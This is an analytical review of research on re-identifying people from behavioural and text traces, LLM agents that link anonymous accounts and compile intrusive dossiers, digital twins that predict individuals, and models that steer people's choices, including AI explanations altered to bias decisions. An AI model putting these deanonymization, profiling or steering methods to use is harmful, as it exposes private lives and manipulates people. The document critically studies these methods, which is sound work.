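| 10 times larger | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 times larger | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 times larger | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 |

The last column matters most for behavioral stylometry, and its errors are the largest for tenfold forecasts. The formula assumes that a person's fingerprint never changes, but the way people play, type or travel does change. Rocher and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee for such data, only evidence that the curve fits.

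For crowds 1,000 times larger, the law's predictions are not much better than numbers picked at random, which have a typical error of 28.7 points for machine-learning matching. The study nevertheless forecasts that a face-recognition system could identify 62% of people on Earth from a single photograph. This forecast is speculative because it extrapolates from a test on one million faces to a population more than 7,000 times larger.

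Methods with similar accuracy in a pool of 100 people can differ enormously in larger pools. The face-recognition system lost accuracy slowly as the pool grew. Accuracy fell quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people for a system that recognized authors by their writing, tested on 500 people, and for one that recognized phone users by their pattern of contacts. Rocher and colleagues conclude that finding the author of a comment among all the internet users in a country might work only for a few people with unusual styles or topics. Accuracy at one pool size is therefore a poor guide to accuracy across a city or a country, and studies of decision traces would be easier to interpret if they reported accuracy at several pool sizes.

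### Why a small error rate can produce thousands of false matches

The typing system TypeNet had an equal error rate of 4.8%. Suppose an analyst uses it to compare an unsigned sample of typing with samples from 100,000 people, one of whom is the typist. At the threshold for that error rate, the typist has a 95.2% chance of matching, and about 4,800 of the other 99,999 people also match. If the analyst picks one match at random, the chance of picking the typist is about 1 in 5,000.

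To expect less than one false match, the analyst would need a check that accepts fewer than 1 in 100,000 strangers. The analyst could also rank the candidates by similarity. Picking the top one should work better than picking at random from everyone who passes, but the equal error rate doesn't show how much better.

A check with this error rate can still help when combined with other evidence. It removes about 95% of the candidates, which provides 4.4 of the 16.6 bits needed to identify one person in 100,000. If the analyst also knows that the typist lives in a town with 1% of the candidates, about 48 false matches remain.

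More typing samples would help, but less than they would if errors on different samples were independent. With independent errors, requiring a person to pass four separate checks would leave an average of half a false match, although it would also reject the real typist 18% of the time. But a stranger who types with a similar rhythm to the typist's in one sample will probably do so in the next, so more false matches would remain.

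### When the person may not be in the pool

The scaling law describes closed-set tests. In an open-set search, the system also has to recognize when nobody fits. Two measures of its performance are *recall*, the share of people in the pool whom it identifies correctly, and *precision*, the share of its answers that are right.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a formula that shows how precision depends on the chance π that the person is in the pool:

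precision = πR / [πR + πW + (1 − π)F]

R is recall, W is the share of people in the pool for whom the system names someone else, and F is the share of absent people for whom it names anyone at all. Suppose R is 50%, and W and F are both 5%. In 1,000 searches, the results would be:

| Searches in which the person is in the pool | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
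| 500 | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 9% |

The system is equally good in every row. Its answers become unreliable in later rows because there are fewer people for it to find, while the number of wrong answers stays the same. A closed-set test corresponds to the first row, so its results can be very misleading about a search through, say, banned players' records for the owner of a new account.

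The usual remedy is to give each possible match a confidence score and have the system abstain unless a score exceeds a threshold. The score may depend on how similar the two records are, or on how far the best candidate is ahead of the runner-up. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

Language models can also rate their own confidence. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) asked models to identify people from interview transcripts. They based the synthetic interviews on the public web pages of 822 real people, so they could check every answer. For the six best configurations, 18% to 45% of all the names the models suggested were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they gave with high confidence.

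Depending on the configuration, the filter kept between 17% and 92% of the correct identifications. The accuracy of the confidence labels also varied between models and with access to web search. For one model outside the top six, 97% of the names labeled "very high" confidence were right, compared with 44% of those labeled "high". Another was right 99% of the time at "very high" confidence when it could search the web, but only 55% when it could not. Anyone using such labels would have to check them against known cases for the same model and the same kind of search.

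The person being searched for is often very unlikely to be in the pool, and Lermen and colleagues estimated how well matching would work in that case. They split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, and used language models to search 10,000 profiles for each user's later part. They also searched for 5,000 people who had no matching profile. They report that the system could find at least 9% of the people who were present, at 90% precision, even if only one in 10,000 of the people searched for was in the pool.

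The test cannot support that claim. By the formula, such high precision requires the system to name someone for no more than about one absent person in a million. A test with 5,000 absent people cannot measure a rate that low. Even if the system named none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, in which case only about 1.5% of its answers would be right. The test is better evidence of how the system performs when a sizable share of the people are present.

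### Where the name comes from

Linking two anonymous records produces a longer record but doesn't identify the person. If a chess system finds that two accounts belong to the same player, and neither account has a known owner, the player is still anonymous. The link may matter later, because if the player accidentally reveals their identity on one account, the other account could be traced to them too.

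How hard it is to name the person behind a record depends on who is trying. A bank or phone company already has its customers' names, so it can compare an unnamed record with named reference sets right away. An outsider first has to get named data from a source such as a leak, a data seller or something the person has published.

What people type can sometimes identify them, even after a company has removed their names from the data. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a code in place of each user's name. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) recounts how journalists identified one woman from the content of her searches, without needing a second dataset of searches to compare them with.

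A well-known attack on movie ratings used a reference set that people had published. Netflix had released its customers' ratings without their names for a contest to improve its recommendations. In 2008, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could link some of these records to public profiles on the movie site IMDb. Their method compared which movies two people had rated, how highly and when, and gave more weight to a shared obscure movie than to a shared blockbuster. It gave no answer unless the best match was convincing enough.

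The Netflix records were decision traces, since each entry recorded a person's choice to watch and rate a particular movie. Matching a record to a named person could also reveal ratings that the person had not made public. But the attack worked only for people who had also rated movies on a public profile, and it needed data already organized as titles, scores and dates.

### Language models that link accounts

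Most of what people leave online is ordinary text, which methods like the Netflix attack cannot use directly. Lermen and colleagues used language models to turn this text into comparable profiles. The models summarize what each person has revealed, a search narrows the candidates to a shortlist, and the models then compare the shortlisted profiles and give the best match a confidence rating. The team reports recall of up to 68% at 90% precision.

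In one test, researchers chose 987 people who had publicly linked their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then used the system to search for each person's Hacker News account from their LinkedIn profile. At a setting where 90% of its matches were correct, the system found 68.3% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. A version of the Netflix method adapted to jobs, schools and skills found almost none.

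The team projects that recall would still be about 45% among a million candidates, assuming that it falls by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in the pool. Rocher and colleagues found that this assumption can lead to large errors when forecasting top-1 accuracy. Their law cannot replace the projection, because recall at a fixed precision is a different measure, but there is little reason to trust a straight line so far beyond the tested range. Recall at the stricter standard of 99% precision is also uncertain, since the paper gives 45.1% for the full pool in one analysis and 33.0% in another.

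People who link their forum account to their professional profile may have discussed their employer and hometown more freely than someone who wanted to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates their recall. They argue that wrong guesses should be no more common for truly anonymous accounts, so the system's answers would still be reliable.

But precision also depends on the number of correct answers. If hidden accounts were harder to identify, and the system made a tenth as many correct guesses but just as many wrong ones, precision would fall from 90% to 47%. The system would need a higher threshold to remain reliable, which would lower recall further.

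A smaller test used real anonymized records. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent, a language model that can search the web by itself, the transcripts of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It proposed names for 11 of them, and the team judged nine to be correct. The team had no list of participants to check against, so the true number is uncertain. In similar tests on forum profiles, each search cost between $1 and $4.

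Wen and Li's results show how much identification rates depend on who is being identified. Their best systems identified about 48% of the people in the synthetic interviews, all of whom had introduced themselves in a public question-and-answer forum and had web pages about them. When they searched all 1,250 real interviews in a larger version of the Anthropic collection, they found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4%. Some of the other participants may also be identifiable, but the gap suggests that results for people with unusually public lives do not apply to everyone else.

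Their study also found an unexpected source of named reference data in the models' own training data. Three models identified between 15% and 28% of the people in the synthetic interviews without searching the web. The interviews contained no names, so the models must have used information about those people from their training data.

These methods work mainly with facts that people disclose, such as their profession, city, school or unusual hobby. Lermen and colleagues note that studies of writing style treat similar topics as a distraction to remove, whereas their system relies mainly on what people write about. That may explain why it works among 89,000 candidates, while the performance of the author-recognition system that Rocher and colleagues examined declined so quickly. Because these methods rely on disclosed facts, the results provide almost no evidence about decision style.

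The closest they come is a test that tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' comments in a general movie forum with the same users' comments in more specialized ones. The profiles contained only movie reviews, so the evidence was which movies people discussed, when, and what they thought of them. At 90% precision, the system found 8.5% of users. It found 3.1% of those with one movie in common between their two profiles and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

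This fits the general pattern that identifying someone well takes many choices rather than a few. But the models could also use details from the text, such as praise for an actor in a particular scene. Nobody was named, because both profiles came from the same pseudonymous account.

Behavioral matching and text could also be used together. A person who never writes anything revealing on a gaming account may do so on another account, and similar play could link the two. None of these studies tests this.

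### A real attempt to name people in search records

A test by d'Entremont and colleagues shows how all these obstacles combine. European competition law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines, and the European Commission has specified how to anonymize the data first. The team received a sample of the anonymized data and tried to find named people in it.

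The researchers started with people who had taken part in events such as conferences and sports competitions, because the event suggested when a person might have traveled and what they might have searched for. They built a profile of each person from public sources and looked for matching searches. Google, which has the original records, then checked the suspected matches.

The team re-identified 0.094% of the 98,501 people they targeted, or about 93. That is far below the rates in the account-linking studies, for several possible reasons. The data were only a sample, so many of the targets may not have been in them. The Commission's rules also remove searches that contain certain identifying details, and an ethics board had limited what the team could do. The test measures only the combined effect, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

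The team spent an average of about three hours, or €105, on each verified match, not counting Google's checks or fees for the AI model. An intruder who would settle for identifying anyone could therefore do so cheaply, but one looking for a particular person from the target group would succeed only about once in 1,060 cases. Without Google's help, an intruder would also not know which suspected matches were right.

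The result applies to people who attend public events, and the rate varied by country and region. The team had less success when they started from unusual searches and tried to work out who had made them, although they suggest a more focused effort might do better. They also assumed, without testing it, that the software for finding names in the searches worked well.

### Dossiers on people whose names are known

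An investigator who already has a name has a different task, to find out more about that person. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues tested an AI agent on this task with consenting volunteers. The agent used public online sources to answer intrusive questions about the volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts. It did as well as professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the costs as $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the investigators.

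The agent also wrote full dossiers, which volunteers read and rated. They estimated that a typical dossier would have taken a person 30 hours to compile. 爱范儿 reports that the agent investigated about 140 people for roughly $100 each, and that the 89 who read their dossiers rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average. Some dossiers revealed affairs, relatives or home addresses that people thought they had kept private. More than a quarter of the readers thought the information could seriously harm them or someone close to them.

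The comparison with professionals is stronger evidence than the 30-hour figure, which was only the volunteers' guess at how long the work would take. The volunteers also rated the accuracy, but they are well placed to recognize mistakes about their own lives, and an outside reviewer could not have confirmed a hidden affair. The study doesn't show how well the agent would do on people who would have refused to take part, and those people may have less information online.

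*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) reports that its agent found more facts about people than human experts, who found an average of 15.4. In one version, the work took about five minutes per person.

These agents collect public facts about a specified person. They do not identify anyone from a decision trace, and their success is not evidence that a person's choices have a recognizable style. But they can make re-identification easier by supplying the named reference data that an outsider usually lacks. Two to four known times and places are often enough to single out a phone record, and the facts an agent collects might include some of them. Thees and colleagues have shown that agents can identify the people behind some location traces.

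Lower costs mainly affect how often someone makes the attempt. The study of Google's search data describes the overall risk as a product:

risk = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

Paleka and colleagues argue that the cost of investigating someone used to protect ordinary people, since few were worth the effort. At $16 per investigation instead of $300, a stalker, an employer or a government could investigate many more people, even if the agent were no better than a professional at finding any one of them.

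## Predicting a specific person's choices and traits outside games

Predicting what someone will do while shopping or using a phone is harder than predicting a chess move. A chess model is given the whole board and usually only a few dozen moves are legal, but a model of a shopper or phone user has data on only part of what the person sees, and the person could do almost anything next. Researchers try to compensate by giving language models long interviews with the person, hundreds of their survey answers or months of their trading records. To measure how much this information helps, they can compare the model's accuracy with and without it. When people have answered the same questions twice, the consistency of their answers indicates how predictable those answers are.

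### Simulations built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built a simulation of each of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer asked each participant about their life and opinions for about two hours, making up follow-up questions as it went. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a 44-item personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

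To predict an answer, the researchers gave a language model the person's interview transcript, their other survey answers or both, and told it to respond as that person would. The first version used GPT-4o. A later revision of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports these results:

| Information about the person | Survey answers matched | Personality error (1–5 scale) | Error in games (0–1 scale) |
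|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common or average answer) | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Predictions from age, race, education and other demographics were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview and surveys together added 13.5 percentage points. Some of this gain comes from answers that people had already given in the interview. The team removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one in ten of the rest and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Predictions from a fifth of the transcript were 67.1% accurate, almost as accurate as those from all of it.

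In the games, the only test with money at stake, none of this information helped the simulations do better than guessing the average choice, even though people's choices were stable enough over two weeks to be somewhat predictable. The simulations tended to choose the option that earned the most, while real people were less calculating. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values but not how they act on them when money is involved. Self-reports therefore seem to predict people's other statements much better than their actions.

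### What "86% of retest consistency" means

Many accounts of this work instead quote accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reported that the original simulations replicated people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. An updated abstract, reproduced in *generative agent simulations of 1 000 people*, gave 86% for simulations based on both interviews and surveys, and 74% for those based only on demographics.

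These figures are ratios of the simulations' accuracy to participants' consistency. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, and 86% of 79.5% is about 68%, so the simulations got almost one answer in three wrong. The ratio also makes weak methods look good. Always giving the most common answer scores 75%, without using any information about the individual. On a scale where that method scores 0 and matching the person's own consistency scores 100, the 86% becomes about 45. The newer result, 72.8% of answers predicted correctly, becomes about 67, a substantial improvement.

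The ratio can exceed 100%, and a ratio of 100% would not mean perfect prediction. A person who splits their answers 60/40, like the chess player in the earlier example, repeats their answer only 52% of the time. A model that always predicts the more common answer would be right 60% of the time, so it would score 115%.

The paper's correlation of 0.86 for personality also needs careful interpretation because, as *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out, it compares answers within each person. It measures whether the model correctly predicts that someone is, say, more agreeable than neurotic, which is true of many people. This is why simulations based only on demographics reached 0.73 even though their average error was no lower than that from giving everyone the average score.

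Testing whether predictions correctly identify who is more extraverted than whom requires a correlation across people. For the GPT-4o simulations, that correlation ranged from 0.35 for agreeableness to 0.68 for neuroticism. For the economic games, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, which is close to no relationship.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Companies sell simulations of this kind as *digital twins*, language models that answer as a particular real person would. Peng and colleagues report that one start-up, Simile, raised $100 million. Park and two of his coauthors founded it after their initial analysis.

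An earlier study created twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. The twins were 72% accurate on held-back questions, which was 88% of the people's own consistency when they answered the same questions twice. But the study did not compare the twins with simulations that had only demographic information.

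Peng and colleagues ran a harder test with the same people. They invited everyone back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job. The team divided the gap between the person's answer and the twin's by the width of the scale, and defined accuracy as one minus the average result. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

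| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% sounds good until one sees that random answers reach 63% and a model with no information about the person reaches 73%. The full set of answers was not significantly more accurate than demographics alone. (The model with no personal information has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

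The correlation improved but is still weak. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.2 means that a twin's predictions would correctly identify which of two random people scores higher on an outcome about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

Correlation can improve even when accuracy does not. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might give 3 for both. Full twins might give 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point for each.

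The main problem was that the twins were too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve this. The highest correlation in any version was 0.232.

Park and colleagues later ran a similar check on their own simulations and got a better result. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the real person's answers on 73% of survey questions and a generic simulation's answers on 64%. Opus 5.5 may be better at using personal information than the models in the twin study. The questions were also easier to predict from what people had already said, since the General Social Survey covers attitudes and life circumstances that tend to come up in a life-story interview.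 Many of the twin study's questions involved situations that people had never discussed. The two results are therefore compatible, and the twin study's result is probably a better guide to how well a twin would predict a new kind of decision.

### Centaur predicts people in general

Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, models people in general, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside digital twins. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, its training data contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted behavior better than the specialized models for those experiments. Pirolli argues that this makes it a model of behavior rather than of the thinking behind it.

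Centaur can adapt to a person only through their earlier choices in the same experiment, which are part of its input. It has no separate model or style vector for each person.

A simulator can reproduce a population's mix of strategies without helping to determine which strategy a particular person uses. In one experiment, for example, participants make a choice that usually, but not always, leads to a particular second choice, after which they may win a reward. Some people plan ahead using these odds, others repeat whichever choice was last rewarded, and many do a bit of both. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes how Centaur's simulated participants showed much the same mix of strategies as real ones.

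Centaur also predicted the choices of real participants it had not seen in training. Its average score in this experiment is equivalent to assigning a probability of about 60% to the choice a person made, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. Peng and colleagues got worse results when they based their twins on Centaur instead of GPT-4.1. They suggest this may be because Centaur is built on a weaker language model, or because their questions differed from its training data.

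### Predicting trades, purchases and phone use

Records of what people do are better evidence about their decisions than surveys, which record what they say. In *BehaviorBench*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used public records from Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy and sell shares that pay out if a particular event happens. They selected 2,000 wallets, the pseudonymous accounts from which people trade, and asked language models to predict later decisions made from each one.

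One task was to predict which outcome a wallet would end up backing in a market. Accuracy was 53.1% without any history, and the best model reached 73.2% with a written profile based on the wallet's past behavior. The other task was to predict whether the wallet's next trade would be a purchase or a sale. For this task, the wallet's recent trades worked better than a profile, raising accuracy from 52.9% to 75.4%.

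Relevant profiles worked better than randomly chosen ones, so these large gains don't come only from giving the models more text. But some of the improvement on trades may come from the fact that recent trades show whether a wallet holds any shares, and someone without shares can't sell. A simple rule based on the wallet's current holdings would be a more demanding baseline than a model with no history. History didn't help every model, and one small model did slightly worse with profiles than the no-history baseline.

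These traders have no retest score, because the same market never recurs under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues also caution that a wallet may not represent one person, since people may share a wallet or own several, and software makes some of the trades. The team excluded trades from 2026, when a sharp rise in volume suggested more automation.

The evidence from shopping is less encouraging. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) found that language models available at the time predicted a real shopper's exact next action in only about 12% of cases. The test is strict because the model has to name the exact product clicked or words typed into the search box.

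Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer-R1*, trained a model on the Amazon sessions of 49 people. They also gave it a *persona* for each shopper, a description based on surveys and interviews about personality and shopping preferences. The model predicted 39.6% of next actions with the persona and 37.8% without it, a difference of 16 actions out of 902, so it had mostly learned how people shop in general.

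The persona seemed more useful for predicting how a session would end. The score for telling purchases from abandoned sessions rose from 59.7 to 79.5 out of 100, but this result is uncertain because the test data included only 40 abandoned sessions.

When the team paired each shopper with another shopper's persona, accuracy on next actions fell to 28.9%, from 39.6% with the right persona. This gap overstates how much the right persona helps, because the model had learned to rely on the persona and was considerably less accurate with a wrong one than with none.

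Phone use offers a longer record. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) studied a month of screenshots from 20 people. An AI system had turned the screenshots into written descriptions of about 360,000 actions. They trained a separate model, LongNAP, on each person's first two weeks and tested it on the fourth week. The model takes the person's last 16 actions, searches its notes on their past behavior for relevant ones, and predicts the next eight actions.

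Another language model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by how similar it was to what the person did. LongNAP averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for Gemini 3 Flash when it had only the recent actions and 0.27 when it could also look up earlier ones. A version of LongNAP trained on ten other people averaged about 0.26 on five new users. Much of LongNAP's advantage therefore seems to have come from training on the individual, although the comparison is rough because the test data differed.

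Even so, only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored 0.5 or more, the level at which a prediction gets most of the actions right but misses some details. The share was 25.9% among the 10% of cases in which the model was most confident. Some people were much easier to predict than others, with average scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.46.

The team used the same scoring model in training and testing, so some of LongNAP's gain may come from learning what that model scores highly. Two of the researchers also compared predictions by hand and preferred LongNAP's 79% of the time, so the shared scoring model is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

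These figures look poor beside the 80.2% accuracy that Elsaghbini and colleagues reported for predicting the next website, but that task was much easier than predicting the next eight things someone will do on a phone. The model had to name only one site, people often return to the same few, and the test covered only browsing sessions with more than ten visits. How predictable a person seems depends heavily on how broadly researchers define an action.

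### Inferring traits from likes and purchases

In the best-known early study of trait inference, published in 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted volunteers' traits from the Facebook pages they had "liked", using data from more than 58,000 people. Their model distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an AUC of 0.85 and gay men from straight men with an AUC of 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5. Few of the gay users had liked pages that explicitly mentioned homosexuality, so the model relied mostly on indirect clues.

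Personality was harder to infer. Predicted and measured scores correlated at about 0.4 for both openness and extraversion, which means the model can correctly pick the more extraverted of two random people about 63% of the time.

In 2015, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported that a model based on Facebook likes judged personality more accurately than people's Facebook friends did. The model's advantage was small. The correlations were 0.56 for the model and 0.49 for the friends, which means the model would rank two random people correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 66% for the friends.

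Purchases seem to reveal less about broad personality traits. In a 2019 study, Joe Gladstone, Sandra Matz and Alain Lemaire compared two million bank spending records with questionnaires from 2,193 account holders. The average correlation was 0.15 for the five main personality traits and 0.33 for materialism, which is more closely related to spending. Play may reveal even less, since a vector describing a player's chess style can identify the player without matching any named trait.

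Language models can infer traits from what people say about their lives. In the table above, interviews and surveys reduced the average personality error from 0.65 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale, about halfway to the average difference between people's own answers when asked twice. The older GPT-4o simulations matched people's political party identification 74% of the time and their self-rated health 60% of the time. People repeated their own answers about 80% of the time on both questions. These results are not directly comparable with those from likes, because some participants probably discussed their politics or health in the interview.

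### Why a model can be right about groups and wrong about individuals

Suppose a company uses a model whose predictions of extraversion have a correlation of 0.4 with people's actual scores, and picks the 1,000 people with the highest predictions out of 10,000. If the scores follow a bell curve, the group's average extraversion will be about 0.7 standard deviations above the population's. The company can rely on this average because errors in both directions mostly cancel out across 1,000 people. But about 23% of the group will be less extraverted than the population average, and the company cannot tell from the model which ones.

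Averaging over many people cancels errors that point in different directions, but not a mistake that the model makes about everyone. The average answer of the digital twins differed from that of the real people by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from surveying eight to ten people. Park and colleagues also tested whether their simulations could reproduce the results of five psychology experiments. Even the simulations that used interviews and surveys typically overstated the effects almost fivefold. Predictions about groups therefore need to be tested separately from predictions about individuals.

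When a trait is rare, most flags are wrong, as in checks for rare cheating. A model with an AUC of 0.88 could correctly flag 80% of gay men and wrongly flag 20% of straight men. If 5% of 10,000 men were gay, it would flag 400 gay men and 1,900 straight men.

An advertiser can tolerate such errors, because showing an ad to the wrong person costs very little. The errors do much more harm to the person if an employer, a lender or an insurer relies on the profile. Someone whom a model wrongly labels as unreliable or ill may lose a job or pay more for insurance, and they can't correct a profile they don't know about. In a country that prosecutes homosexuality, a prediction that someone is gay may be just as dangerous to them if it is wrong.

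These errors may also be larger for some groups. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Better information about individuals might reduce this problem. In Park and colleagues' study, the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 percentage points when the model had only demographics and 2.7 points when it had interviews and surveys. But collecting this information requires people to reveal far more about themselves.

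## Using a model of a person to steer their choices

A company with a model that predicts how a customer will respond to different offers can choose the offer most likely to get the response it wants. It can test thousands of sequences of offers on the model, then use the most successful one on the customer. The company can do this without giving the customer any argument, as long as it controls something the customer reacts to, such as the size, order or timing of the offers.

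If p₁ is the predicted probability that the person makes the wanted choice at the first step, p₂ at the second and so on, the search looks for the sequence of offers that will

maximize p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T

over T steps. This sum is the expected number of wanted choices. Each offer affects later probabilities as well as the next one, so the best sequence may begin with offers that lose money. The search also needs a limit, such as a budget, because otherwise the answer may simply be to pay the person every time.

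### Steering players with well-timed rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this approach on people. They trained a small neural network on records of people doing a task, so that it could predict each choice from what the person had done and seen so far. They then trained a second program, the *adversary*, by trial and error to steer the network's choices, because training it on people would have taken far too many rounds. Finally, they used the adversary on new participants recruited online.

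In one task, participants chose 100 times between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice produced a smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one of the squares, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Participants still chose the target 70% of the time.

The adversary succeeded because people see a reward only if they choose the square it is on. It tended to place rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If someone has an 80% chance of choosing the target, they will miss a reward on the other square four times out of five. If the adversary placed all 25 of the other square's rewards at such moments, the person would find only about five.

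The team used the same method in two more tasks:

| Task | People in training data | People tested | Limit on the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two squares | 484 | 157 | 25 rewards per square | Target chosen 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split |
| Press a key or hold back | 770 | 139 | 10% of the 350 signals mean "hold back" | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
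| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 209 (profit), 155 (fairness) | Five possible repayment rates, from 0% to 100% | Higher profit for the adversary, or more equal earnings |

In the key-pressing task, the adversary controlled only the timing of the "hold back" signals. It spread them out but put more near the end, when people made more mistakes. The effect was small, about two extra errors in 350 trials.

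In the investment task, participants received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. A version trained to maximize its own profit repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to equalize total earnings, left a smaller gap between the players than random repayments did. Both relied on people investing more after a good repayment. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, also finds that a partner's repayment rate is the main influence on how trust develops.

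Dezfouli and colleagues fitted each network to pooled records from other people and did not adjust it to individual participants. In the square and investment tasks, the network received each participant's choices during the session, so the adversary could respond to what that person had just done. In the key-pressing task, the network received no information about the participant. The study is good evidence that a model of human choice can help steer people in a simple task, but it does not show that a model of one person's long-term habits would work better.

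### A hand-written rule that worked as well

The square task came from a competition to find out whether quantitative models influence choices better than psychological principles do. Dan and Loewenstein announced the competition in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), and the winning entry used a psychological principle. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a rule based on the idea that people like patterns they can predict.

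Their program at first rewarded every second consecutive choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the participant tried the other square, the pattern stopped and resumed only when they committed to the target again. The program placed many of the other square's rewards when the participant expected a reward from the target, and saved the rest for the end.

The 262 participants who faced this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who faced the learned adversary. Steering people this strongly therefore doesn't require a fitted model, but the two results come from separate studies, so they don't show that the methods are equally good.

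It may not require much information about the individual either. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account of the winning entry, the team's best fixed schedule of rewards produced a preference of about 64% without reacting to the participant's choices. Reacting to those choices may therefore account for only about six of the 20 percentage points above an even split, although the fixed and adaptive schedules also differed in other ways.

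The steering slightly reduced participants' earnings. Those who chose the target 40% to 60% of the time found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6, a difference worth about three cents.

Results from this task probably exaggerate how easily someone could steer an important decision. The program controlled every outcome, and participants had no other information and no prior reason to prefer either square. Someone choosing a loan can compare lenders or ask a friend. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' rule had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations, while a meta-analysis they cite of *nudges*, small changes to how people encounter a choice, found an average effect of only 0.04 after correcting for publication bias.

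The experiments also measured choices only during the steering. *Rooted in Choice*, a researcher's account of work on personal choice biases, suggests that measuring these biases may be more useful than trying to change them, because changes produced by feedback may not last.

### Steering people through an AI's explanations

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) applied a similar method to people who make decisions with advice from an AI. Participants judged, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each fact about the person, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the recommendation.

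Li and Yin used decisions by 272 people in total to train one model for each of four tasks. The models predicted whether a participant would say yes or no with 65% to 79% accuracy. The researchers then searched for explanation scores that would make participants more likely to give the answer they wanted. In the income task, they tried to get participants to say that men earned more than $50,000 and women earned less. The AI's recommendation stayed the same, and the altered scores still had to support it.

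New participants made significantly more unfair decisions with the altered explanations than with standard ones in three of the four tasks, by at least one of two measures of fairness. The evidence was weaker in the fourth. When Li and Yin instead searched for explanations that would help people judge when to trust the AI, accuracy improved in three tasks.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as useful and transparent as the standard ones. This suggests they didn't notice a problem, though asking them directly whether the explanations were genuine would have been a better test. As in the square task, the models described people in general. Unlike in that task, the influence came from giving participants false information about why the AI had made its recommendation.

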